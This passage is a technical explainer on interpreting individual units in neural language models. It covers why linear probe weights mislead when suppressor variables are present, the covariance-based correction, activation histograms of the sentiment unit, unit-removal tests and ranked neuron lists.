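Suppose two units have activations h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the signal, such as grammatical number, and n is anything else that affects the activation, such as the position in the sentence. The best way to recover s is to subtract h₂ from h₁, so the probe's weights are 1 and −1. The two units look equally important in a weight plot. Someone might even call unit 2 a "singular unit" because its weight is negative, though its average activation is the same after singular and plural subjects.

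Statisticians call h₂ a suppressor variable, a term that goes back to Horst (1941). *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. A model that includes the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately, so sex gets a nonzero weight even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

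A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than that of the unit with the signal. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ in channel 1 but not in channel 2. Because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, the best classifier adds the channels, giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the class is 0.92 for the classifier's output, 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

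*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that other common measures of importance share the problem. One of them, permutation importance, shuffles a unit's values among the examples and measures how much the predictions worsen. Shuffling h₂ disrupts the subtraction, so h₂ receives a high importance score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms this analytically for a two-feature problem in which the features are positively correlated.

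These scores accurately describe the probe, which does depend on h₂. The language model might depend on it too. If a later step in the network recovers grammatical number by the same subtraction, changing h₂ would disturb the choice of verb even though h₂ carries no information about number. The weight on h₂ is therefore not enough to conclude that unit 2 tracks number.

### From weights to covariances

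Haufe and colleagues derived a correction that applies to any linear probe. Let ŝ = Σ_k w_k h_k be the probe's output before the constant and σ, and shift every activation so that its average is zero. The weights show how to calculate ŝ from the units. To see how strongly ŝ appears in each unit, they reverse the direction and write

h_j = a_j ŝ + ε_j

where ε_j is whatever part of the activation is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over all examples removes ε_j and leaves

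Cov(h_j, ŝ) = a_j Var(ŝ)

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Since ŝ is a weighted sum of the activations, its covariance with unit j is Σ_k Cov(h_j, h_k) w_k. If K is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of units, the result for all units at once is

a = K w / Var(ŝ)

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and a an activation pattern. The values in a are the corrected weights.

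In the noise-cancelling example, let s and n be uncorrelated, with variances V_s and V_n. Then h₁ has variance V_s + V_n, h₂ has variance V_n, and their covariance is V_n. Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives

unit 1: (V_s + V_n) × 1 + V_n × (−1) = V_s

unit 2: V_n × 1 + V_n × (−1) = 0

The probe's output is s, so Var(ŝ) = V_s, and dividing by it gives a = (1, 0). The corrected value for unit 2 is 0, however strong the noise is.

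The table shows the results of the same formula for three other cases, assuming that s and n are independent with variance 1 and that the probe recovers s exactly.

| Activations | Probe weights | Each unit's correlation with s | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n | 1, −1 | 0.71, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h₁ = s + n, h₂ = s + 2n | 2, −1 | 0.71, 0.45 | 1, 1 |
| h₁ = s, h₂ = s (L2 penalty) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
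| h₁ = s, h₂ = s (L1 penalty) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the second row, unit 2 rises with the signal but has a negative weight, because the probe uses it mainly to remove noise. The correction makes its value positive. It also gives a nonzero value to the copy that the L1 probe dropped, since that unit still varies with the probe's output.

For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, w = K⁻¹ Cov(h, y), so the corrected weights K w are just the covariances of each unit with the label y. With two classes, these are proportional to m₁ − m₀, the difference in averages on which Hahn and Baroni's correlations are based. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that, in this case, the corrected weights are no easier to interpret than an analysis of one channel at a time. The equivalence is only approximate for logistic regression or a penalised probe. A probe on the whole state still shows how much one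 can read from all the units together, but it adds little to a unit-by-unit scan when ranking single units.

The corrected weights also have limits. They describe the probe's output, which is a poor estimate of the category if the probe is inaccurate. They can't separate categories that occur together. If positive reviews contain more exclamation marks, a unit that tracks exclamation marks will get a nonzero corrected weight for sentiment. The weights still depend on scale, because a unit with a wide range can have a large covariance with the output even when the correlation is weak.

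### How often weights mislead

Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid to measure how much a distractor distorts a classifier's weights. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, trained logistic regression probes, and correlated the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. Correcting the weights raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label matched the true pattern equally well.

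All the probes, including the L1 probe, put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. L1 limits how many channels the probe uses, but a channel may have a non-zero weight because it helps cancel noise. The L1 probe's short list of non-zero weights is therefore not necessarily a list of relevant channels.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that these examples have unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain at rest and added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes' recordings, varying the signal's strength and how many electrodes carried it. Electrodes without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and widespread.

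This fits the algebra. If n has a tenth of the standard deviation of s, then h₂ still has a weight of −1, but its typical contribution is only a tenth of the signal's. However, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary how the noise was correlated between electrodes, and that correlation creates suppressors. They also concede that it is hard to know how strong and widespread the signal is in a given real problem. They recommend combining tests of single channels with both sparse and distributed classifiers.

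The sentiment unit clearly carries a strong signal. A suppressor on its own would classify reviews no better than chance, but this unit gets 92.30% of them right, so its weight can't come from cancelling noise alone. There is no such evidence for the smaller weights in the same plot, and some of them could belong to suppressors.

Pahde and colleagues tested the correction on trained image networks. They inserted artificial features into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared the activations with and without each feature to find the direction in which it moved them. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the corrected weights lay closer to that direction than the classifier's own weights did. The original weights separated the two groups of images better, as expected, because training had optimised them for that. Units in a language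 LSTM may be correlated differently, so the size of the improvement may not carry over, but the algebra does not depend on the type of network.

### Checks on a large weight

The easiest precaution is to standardise the activations before training, by subtracting each unit's mean in the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures the change in log-odds when the unit's activation rises by one standard deviation, and the penalty no longer depends on the unit's original scale. In Pahde and colleagues' tests, rescaling brought the classifier's weights closer to the true direction, though the corrected weights were still better.

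Refitting the probe on resampled data shows how much a weight depends on the particular training examples. The researcher draws a new training set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, retrains the probe, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. If a probe with an L1 penalty gives the largest weight to one unit in some runs and to another unit in others, the two units are probably near-copies. For word-level categories, resampling whole sentences or documents is better because neighbouring positions are not independent. Resampling does not expose suppressors. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, the misleading weights were highly stable across datasets and would have passed a significance test.

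Varying the penalty can expose suppressor units. In the noise-cancelling example, with s and n of variance 1 and squared error in place of the logistic loss, an L2 penalty of strength λ gives weights proportional to (1 + λ, −1). With no penalty, the two weights are equal in size. At λ = 9, the suppressor's weight is a tenth the size of the other. As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the units' covariances with the label, which the correction aims to recover. A large weight that shrinks much faster than the others is therefore suspect. Choosing λ for the best accuracy, as is usual, doesn't reliably remove these weights. Haufe and colleagues chose theirs that way, and the large weights on the distractor remained.

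The most informative check is to compare each unit's weight with the unit's own correlation with the category, measured on examples not used to train the probe. If both are large and have the same sign, the unit is a good candidate for further tests. A large weight with a correlation near zero suggests that the unit is a suppressor, while opposite signs suggest that it carries some signal but that the probe uses it mainly to cancel noise. A small weight with a large correlation usually means that other units carry the same information. A researcher who looks only at the largest weights will miss such a unit.

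## Comparing activation histograms

A correlation or a classifier weight describes a unit with one number. A histogram shows how often each activation occurs in each class, so a reader can see how much the classes overlap and where a single cut-off would misclassify examples. The best-known example is Radford and colleagues' histogram of the sentiment unit, which they had found through classifier weights.

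### Building the plot

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the reading position. For the number of a subject, this could be the subject noun or the last word before the verb. Radford and colleagues used the end of each review, after adding a space. They also replaced line breaks inside the review with spaces, because line breaks separated the reviews in the training text and might have made the model reset its state.
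2. Choose the cell state or the hidden state. Radford and colleagues used the cell state after tanh.
3. Record one value per example. Neighbouring positions in a review have similar activations, so counting all of them would make the sample look much larger than it is and give long reviews more influence.
4. Draw one histogram per class, using the same bins for each. Bars that show shares of a class make the shapes easy to compare, while bars that show counts also reveal how common each class is.
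5. Fit the cut-off on the training examples only. The researcher tries each possible cut-off, keeps the one with the fewest training errors, and applies it unchanged to the test examples. With thousands of training reviews, a single cut-off can hardly overfit, but with twenty nouns it easily can.

### The sentiment unit on film reviews

The reviews came from IMDB, a film website. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) describe them in *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*. The collection has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. No film appears in both sets, so a classifier gains little by memorising titles or actors.

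The sentiment unit's histogram has two peaks, with a clear separation between positive and negative reviews. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly. A probe on all 4,096 units classified 92.88% correctly, a difference of 145 reviews. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

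The small difference shows that the unit is nearly sufficient for this task, but other units may also carry the information, because adding even an exact copy of the unit to the probe would not improve accuracy.

The difference between using the unit alone and using all the units is also larger on short texts. Donnelly and Roegiest trained classifiers on the released model's activations, using 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. On IMDB, the unit alone scored 91.46% and all the units scored 92.28%. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the scores were 88.52% and 91.76%, so the unit alone made about 39% more errors. On two other collections of short reviews, it scored about three percentage points lower than all the units. "Almost all" is therefore fair for long film reviews but too strong for single sentences.

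### Measuring the separation

Suppose that the activations in each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation σ. The distance between the class averages m₁ and m₀, in standard deviations, is

d = (m₁ − m₀) / σ

A cut-off halfway between the averages is d/2 standard deviations from each, so the share of each class on the correct side is Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

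AUC does not depend on a cut-off and is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one. The difference between two such activations has a mean of dσ and a standard deviation of σ√2, so it is above zero with probability Φ(d/√2). The table also gives the overlap, which is the area under both curves when each has a total area of one.

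| d | Accuracy at the midpoint, Φ(d/2) | AUC, Φ(d/√2) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 62% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 32% |
| 2.85 | 92.3% | 0.98 | 15% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 5% |

The sentiment unit's accuracy thus corresponds to a d of about 2.85. This value is only a conversion from accuracy, not a measurement, because activations squeezed between −1 and 1 by tanh are unlikely to be normally distributed. AUC doesn't have this problem. Tanh preserves the order of the activations, so it changes d but not the AUC or the accuracy of the best cut-off.

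The correlations from a scan of all the units also convert into d. With equal numbers in the two classes, d = 2r / √(1 − r²). For the German boundary unit that Hahn and Baroni found, the correlation of 0.69 gives a d of 1.9 and a predicted accuracy of 83%. This is close to the 80.8% that the unit scored on new words, so the normal approximation works fairly well there. (The standard deviation in d is the one within a class. The correlation formula used the larger standard deviation over all positions.)

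Some categories have more than two classes, such as the three genders of German. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for a similar problem, finding neurons that respond to particular languages. The method compares a neuron's whole activation distribution for every pair of languages, then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between distributions from different groups is as small as possible. Applied to gender, it would show which gender a unit separates from the other two.

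Other measures keep much less of the histogram. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) counts how often each neuron's activation is above zero for each emotion. One of its scores normalizes these rates to sum to one and computes their entropy, which is low when one emotion accounts for most of the positive activations. This score can mislead in both directions, so the paper is right to also test the selected neurons by intervention. For example, if an LSTM unit is always near 0.8 after plural subjects and near 0.2 after singular ones, its activation is always above zero for both classes, so the entropy is at its maximum and the unit looks unselective. A unit that is above zero for 1% of plurals and never for singulars has the lowest possible entropy, even though it misses 99% of the plurals.

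### One peak or two

The number of peaks in a histogram of all the examples together is a poor guide to how well a unit separates two classes, even though two peaks look like strong evidence that the unit sorts its input into two kinds.

*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) examines a standard classroom example, the heights of men and women, and shows that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread has two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards beyond that. If the averages are closer than two standard deviations, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so their sum does too and has a single peak there. When the averages are exactly two standard deviations apart (d = 2), there is still only one peak, although a cut-off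 can classify 84% of the examples correctly.

In the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, young men averaged 69.3 inches and young women 64.1. The difference of 5.2 inches is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is too small to give the combined histogram two peaks, but a cut-off on height would still identify a person's sex correctly about 82% of the time. Hahn and Baroni's boundary units have values of d between 1.4 and 1.9, so if their activations are roughly normal within each category, none of their histograms has two peaks either.

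When two classes differ in size, their averages must be further apart for the histogram to show two peaks. According to Schilling and colleagues, the averages must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations when one class makes up 30% of the examples. The same kind of calculation gives about 3.9 for a class that makes up 2%. A unit's histogram in running text could therefore have only one peak even if a threshold midway between the averages separates a rare category with 97% accuracy.

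Two peaks can also appear when the unit tracks nothing of interest. Blakeslee's 1914 photograph of 175 college students lined up by height seems to have two peaks, but all of the students were men. In an LSTM, tanh alone can produce two peaks. If a unit's cell state is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its histogram after tanh has peaks near −0.96 and 0.96 and is about half as high in the middle, because tanh compresses large values towards −1 and 1. Any standard deviation above about 0.71 gives two peaks. Radford and colleagues applied tanh before plotting, so the two peaks alone are weak evidence. The separation between the labelled classes is much better evidence, since tanh can't create it.

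### Rare categories

Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, but many linguistic categories are much rarer in ordinary text. Suppose a category is present at 2% of positions, and a unit with one cut-off detects 92% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 92% of the rest (its specificity). In 10,000 positions:

- 200 belong to the category, and the cut-off detects 184 of them.
- 9,800 do not, and the cut-off wrongly marks 784 of them.

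Only 184 of the 968 marked positions, or 19%, are correct. If half of all positions belonged to the category, 92% of the marked positions would be correct, even though the unit and its AUC would be the same.

Overall accuracy is misleading here, since the unit is right at 92% of positions while a classifier that never marks anything is right at 98%. Histograms normalized within each class can also mislead, because the two curves look equally large although one represents 49 times as many positions as the other.

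Raising the cut-off makes more of the unit's marks correct but misses more of the category. If activations in both classes are normally distributed, a cut-off that wrongly marks only 1% of the other positions would detect about 69% of the category, and about 58% of its marks would be correct. To detect 92% of the category with 90% of its marks correct, the unit would need a d of about 4.3. Someone who names a unit after a rare category should therefore report what share of its strong activations in running text belong to that category, as well as its accuracy on a balanced sample.

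### Missing classes

Maas and colleagues labelled IMDB reviews as negative if they gave at most 4 stars out of 10 and positive if they gave at least 7, and excluded reviews with 5 or 6 from the labelled set. The two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank similarly drops the neutral class, which makes up 58,398 of the 318,582 labelled phrases in the training set, according to a Stanford course handout.

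Such a gap can give a histogram two peaks even when the unit tracks a smooth scale. For example, a hypothetical unit's activation might rise linearly with the number of stars, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 stars. If every rating from 1 to 10 has equally many reviews, the unit's histogram has one broad peak in the middle. Removing the 5- and 6-star reviews produces two peaks, with a dip between them about a quarter lower than the peaks. A cut-off at 5.5 stars then classifies 92% of the remaining reviews correctly, almost exactly the sentiment unit's score.

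The sentiment unit could therefore be measuring how positive a text is on a continuous scale, so calling it a "positive/negative switch" would be an overstatement. The collection includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews of any rating, so a researcher could check this by plotting the unit's histogram for those reviews and seeing whether more activations fall in the middle.

The histogram of film reviews also leaves out other kinds of text. OpenAI reports that the model performs worse the further a text departs from reviews. The histogram therefore gives little evidence of how the sentiment unit responds to a news story or a recipe.

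### Correlated cues and subgroups

A unit that follows something other than sentiment could produce the same two peaks. Suppose positive reviews usually end with a recommendation and negative ones with a warning, and this closing line matches the label in 92.3% of reviews. A unit that detected only the closing line would classify 92.3% of reviews correctly.

The location of the errors can suggest whether the unit tracks the category or a cue to it. If the activations in each class are normally distributed and d is 2.85, about 90% of the errors lie within one standard deviation of the cut-off. If the unit follows a cue perfectly, the errors lie at the centre of the wrong peak, so each class has a large peak of its own and a small one where the other class peaks. Sarcastic reviews or wrong labels could also produce these small peaks, so a researcher needs texts in which the category and the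 cue disagree to tell them apart.

A class can also contain a whole subgroup that the unit does not respond to. The invented unit A, for example, responded to a final *s* and so did not respond to "children". If such nouns make up only 5% of the plurals in a test set, they form a bump so small that a reader may mistake it for noise. A separate histogram for irregular plurals would reveal the problem.

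For sentiment, opinions expressed without obvious evaluative words may be such a subgroup. Donnelly and Roegiest compared probes on the final state with probes on the average state over the whole text and found that 30% to 40% of the errors were the same. Some of the shared errors they read were indirect judgements, such as one comparing a film to Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas in a blender. Their probes used all the units, so the sentiment unit alone may fail on somewhat different sentences.

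### The same unit at other positions

The sentiment unit's activation changes throughout a review, so its histogram depends on where in the review the researcher measures the activation. OpenAI gives the example "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The activation falls after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

Donnelly and Roegiest measured how much the ending matters by adding the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to every test text. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of their probes on all the units.

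| Text and probe | Original | One "Wonderful" | One "Terrible" | Ten "Wonderful" | Ten "Terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentences, final state | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 | – | – |
| Stanford sentences, average state | 88.03 | 89.13 | 89.02 | – | – |
| IMDB reviews, final state | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 | 50.30 | 53.17 |
| IMDB reviews, average state | 92.82 | 92.87 | 92.91 | 89.73 | 92.68 |

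It took one word to make the final-state probe fail on single sentences, and ten words on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long. The average state was far more stable in both cases.

These results again cover all the units, but they fit how the sentiment unit behaves. Radford and colleagues describe its activation as a running estimate of local sentiment, and they suspect that the model focuses on the last few sentences of a long document. The histogram at the end of a review is therefore better evidence that the unit tracks the sentiment of the recent text than that it tracks the sentiment of the whole review. The two usually agree, perhaps because reviewers repeat their opinions, as Donnelly and Roegiest suggest.

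The reading position matters just as much for the two number units that Linzen and colleagues found, one for the main subject and one for the most recent noun. Right after the subject, both units could have cleanly separated histograms for singular and plural subjects. After an attractor, the two histograms of the most-recent-noun unit would swap.

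## Retraining the classifier without the unit

A histogram describes a single unit. To find out how much information about the category the other units carry, a researcher can use feature removal, which means deleting that unit from the probe's input, retraining the probe and measuring how far its accuracy falls. The opposite test keeps the unit and deletes all the others, which leaves a threshold classifier. Both tests use activations already recorded from the language model and change only the probe.

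A hypothetical network with two units shows what the two tests can distinguish. Let y be 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, and let n be normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe.

| Unit under test | Other unit | Both units | Without the unit | Unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | n | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| y | y | 100% | 100% | 100% |
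| n | y + n | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| n | y | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, the units are duplicates. The unit under test is both sufficient, because it predicts number perfectly by itself, and redundant, because the probe does just as well without it. In the third row, deleting the unit lowers accuracy by 16 points, although the unit carries no information about number. The unit is a suppressor, and the probe used it to subtract noise from the other unit. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore not enough to show that a unit tracks the category. The unit must also score above chance by itself.

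### Removing the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest ran both tests on the model that Radford and colleagues released. They used four collections of reviews and retrained the probe each time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Texts | All 4,096 units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes short reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
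| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered the probe's accuracy by between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points on three of the collections. On the Stanford sentences accuracy rose slightly, and Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the unit hinders the probe there. But the test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so the rise amounts to about two more sentences classified correctly and is probably due to chance.

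Radford and colleagues claim that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information. This can mean that the unit holds most of it, or that the other units hold little. The unit's own score on IMDB supports the first reading. The second is refuted by the classifier retrained on the other 4,095 units, which also scored within a point of the full probe.

The figures also suggest that the unit and the rest of the state carry largely the same information. If activations are normally distributed, the unit's accuracy of 88.52% on the Stanford sentences corresponds to a d of 2.40, and the other units' accuracy of 91.87% to a d of 2.79. If their errors were also independent, combining them would give a d of √(2.40² + 2.79²) = 3.68, or an accuracy of about 97%. The probe on all the units scored 91.76%, so adding the unit to the others gave no measurable improvement. Presumably, when the model misreads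 a sentence, the error affects both the unit and the rest of the state.

Donnelly and Roegiest then deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn and retrained the probe after every deletion. The best result on the Stanford sentences was 92.15%, after they removed a unit that on its own was barely better than chance. This is again weak evidence that a unit does harm, because the gain amounts to about seven more sentences classified correctly and is the largest of 4,096 gains measured on the same test set. Deleting several of these apparently harmful units together did not substantially improve the result.

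### A hundred units against one

In a further test on the Stanford sentences, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted units cumulatively, from the highest weight in the original probe to the lowest. The probe still matched the sentiment unit's score when about 100 units remained, and then its accuracy dropped steeply. They don't specify whether they ranked units by absolute or signed weight, which affects how surprising this result is. If they used absolute weight, the last hundred units were those the original probe had used least, and their performance is remarkable. If they used signed weight, the last hundred had the most negative weights, and some of them may have been strong predictors all along.

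They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a probe on each. The scores were roughly normally distributed, and most were higher than the sentiment unit's score, which fell in the lower tail. The sentiment unit can't have been responsible for this, because only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included it, given that each had a 100 in 4,096 chance of doing so.

This is good evidence that sentiment information is spread over the state, but it is a lopsided comparison because it sets one unit against many. If 100 units each had a d of 0.24 and independent noise, each alone would be right only 55% of the time, but together they would have a d of 0.24 × √100 = 2.4, which matches the sentiment unit's 88.5%. Real units share much of their noise and would combine less well, but many weak units can still outperform a strong one. The sentiment unit comes close to a hundred others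 combined, which is a sign of how concentrated its information is.

Random sets of units also do well in networks unrelated to sentiment. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that a linear probe on a random 20% of the units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image network, came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on a standard dataset of small images. The number of units needed often depended on the task. We should therefore expect a random set above a certain size to work, and its success is little evidence about any particular unit.

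Comparing the sentiment unit with other single units is fairer than comparing it with sets of 100. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a probe on each unit alone and report that some predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment unit, while many predicted it poorly. This is stronger evidence against a unique sentiment unit than the results for sets of 100, although the best of several thousand scores will be partly due to luck.

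### The language model stays the same

Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the sentiment unit is not necessary for effective classification, and their results support this. They never altered the language model, so their results don't show whether it needs the unit.

In the example of the duplicate units, suppose the model's output layer gives unit 1 a weight of 3 in the choice between "greet" and "greets", and unit 2 a weight of 0. If neither unit affects any other, only unit 1 of the pair affects the model's choice of verb. But the two units give the probe identical columns of numbers, so its accuracy is the same whichever column the researcher deletes. Retraining the probe therefore can't show which unit the model uses.

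In a recurrent network, each unit's hidden state affects the other units at the next step. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit from the probe's input, the remaining 4,095 activations still came from a network in which that unit had been active at every character. Some of those other units may track sentiment only because they receive it from the sentiment unit. If so, fixing the sentiment unit's value inside the running model would remove the information from them too, and the small drop in the table would be a poor measure of what the network loses.

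### Ranked lists of units

Most categories have no unit as prominent as the sentiment unit, so researchers often rank all the units and test the top of the list. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) did this for LSTM language models and translation models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. They trained a logistic regression probe with the elastic net penalty, which combines L1 and L2, to give the most weight to a few strong units without dropping their near-copies. For each label, such as "noun", they sorted the units by absolute weight and selected the top units that together held a small share of the label's total weight. The units selected for any label went at the head of the list, and the researchers added more by raising the share in steps until every unit was ranked.

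They tested the list in two ways. In masking, they set all but the chosen units to zero and left the trained probe's weights alone. In retraining, they trained a new probe on the chosen units only. Both are often called ablation, although the language model stays the same. For part of speech in the English language model, the results of the two tests differ greatly. All the units together scored 92.9%.

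| Units kept | Masking | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 18.4 | 62.4 |
| Top 20% | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Bottom 20% | 24.7 | 79.2 |

The probe's original weights were learned with every unit present. Masking removes most of its inputs without letting it rely more on the rest, so a low score mainly reflects that one probe. Retraining a probe on the remaining units shows how much information they hold. The bottom 20% of units look almost useless under masking, but a probe retrained on them classifies nearly four words in five correctly. The top units stay ahead in both tests, so the ranking carries some information, though far less than the masked scores suggest.

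*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* applied the same ranking to newer models. The recurrent one, ELMo, is built from LSTMs and has 3,072 units in three layers. The first four columns of figures below give ELMo's accuracy with all its units, and with every unit masked except the top 20%, a random 20% or the bottom 20%. The last two columns come from retraining the probe on larger and larger sets of top-ranked units, until its accuracy came within about half a point of the full probe's. Chunking divides a sentence into short phrases, and supertags are detailed labels for a word's syntactic role.

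| Task | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% | Units needed with retraining | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.48 | 83.01 | 30.80 | 15.56 | 368 | 96.22 |
| Semantic tags | 93.29 | 81.23 | 75.82 | 58.32 | 307 | 93.17 |
| Chunking | 93.14 | 82.51 | 70.23 | 64.39 | 983 | 93.08 |
| Supertags | 91.19 | 68.19 | 41.17 | 30.32 | 1,014 | 90.95 |

The top 20% is 614 units. For part of speech, the classifier scored 83% using these units with the rest masked, and 96% after being retrained on only 368 of them.

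The gap between top and bottom under masking in the table is also partly a result of how the study tuned its probes. The study chose the strengths of the two penalties using a score that rewards a small loss of overall accuracy and a wide gap between the accuracy of the top 20% and that of the bottom 20%. Retrained random sets of the same size would be a better comparison for the small selected sets, since random sets can also do well.

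Even the smallest of these sets has about 300 units. The lists are evidence that a fraction of the state is enough to predict parts of speech, but they don't identify a noun unit or a verb unit. A unit near the top of a list could be a suppressor.

### How much a probe can memorise

Part-of-speech scores are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. On the English text that Dalvi and colleagues used, a baseline that assigned each word its most frequent tag, and unknown words the most frequent tag overall, was 91.6% accurate. Their probe on the language model's whole state was 92.9% accurate, so a probe that only identified each word and assigned its usual tag would do almost as well.

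Control tasks measure a probe's ability to memorize labels word by word. They give each word type one random label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) sampled these labels to match the frequencies of the 45 real part-of-speech tags. Because the labels are random, a probe can only guess for words missing from its training set.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have achieved much of its score on the real tags by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity there was higher, at 31.4, perhaps because the word's identity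 is harder to read from that layer.

A probe with fewer inputs can memorise less. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons*, selectivity for part of speech in ELMo (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random tags) rose from 19.82 to 38.51 when the probe used only the 368 selected units. Accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, so accuracy on the random tags must have fallen from about 77% to 58%.

A threshold on a single unit can barely memorise which words have which labels. With 1,000 equally common words and two random labels, the best threshold on an irrelevant unit would classify only about 53% of the words correctly. The full probe can memorise more, so for a category that belongs to words, such as number or part of speech, some of its lead over the single unit may come from memorised words. The other units may therefore add less information about the category than the gap suggests. This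 is less of a concern for the sentiment results, because their labels belong to whole reviews rather than word types.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a plain lookup table, with no learned weights, solves them nearly perfectly. The table returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and 87% of tags are not the most common one, the table is wrong 0.03 × 0.87, or 2.6%, of the time. A high score on random labels therefore does not prove that a probe is complex. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The score is best read as a measure of how easily a particular probe can identify words from particular activations.

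Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but many single-unit studies can guard against memorisation more directly by keeping every test word out of the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that this split makes control tasks unnecessary, because a probe that had only memorised words would be at chance on the test. Hahn and Baroni's stricter boundary test used such a split. A test for plurals also has to vary the endings, as their plural test did.

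### Judging a ranking by its classifier

Researchers usually judge a ranking of units by training a classifier on the top ones and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the ranking, so it can be high for badly chosen units or low for well-chosen ones.

They separated the two by combining rankings and classifiers freely. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT with 768 units per layer. They tested 13 grammatical categories in nine languages at three layers, which gave 156 cases, since not every language has every category. They compared three rankings:

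- The linear ranking sorts units by their absolute weights in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking builds up a set one unit at a time. At each step it adds the unit that most improves a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations.
- The "probeless" ranking, which they introduced, needs no classifier. It sorts units by the difference between their average activations for the different labels.

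They also reversed each ranking, so that the units ranked worst came first, and added a random ranking. They tested each of the seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, using up to 150 units.

In almost half of the 156 cases, the rankings did better than random order, and random order did better than the reversed rankings, as expected. In the others, the choice of classifier mattered more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier, given random or even reversed lists, beat the linear classifier with its own best units. In other cases the linear classifier beat the Gaussian one in the same way, because the Gaussian classifier failed on activations that were far from normally distributed.

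Testing each ranking only with its own classifier would have led to the wrong conclusion in many of these cases. The Gaussian classifier also had lower selectivity once it had enough units, so some of its success came from memorising words. Yet the linear classifier scored higher with the first few units of the Gaussian ranking than with the first few of its own, though its own ranking was better for larger sets. To compare rankings, one should therefore test them all with the same classifier, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second one.

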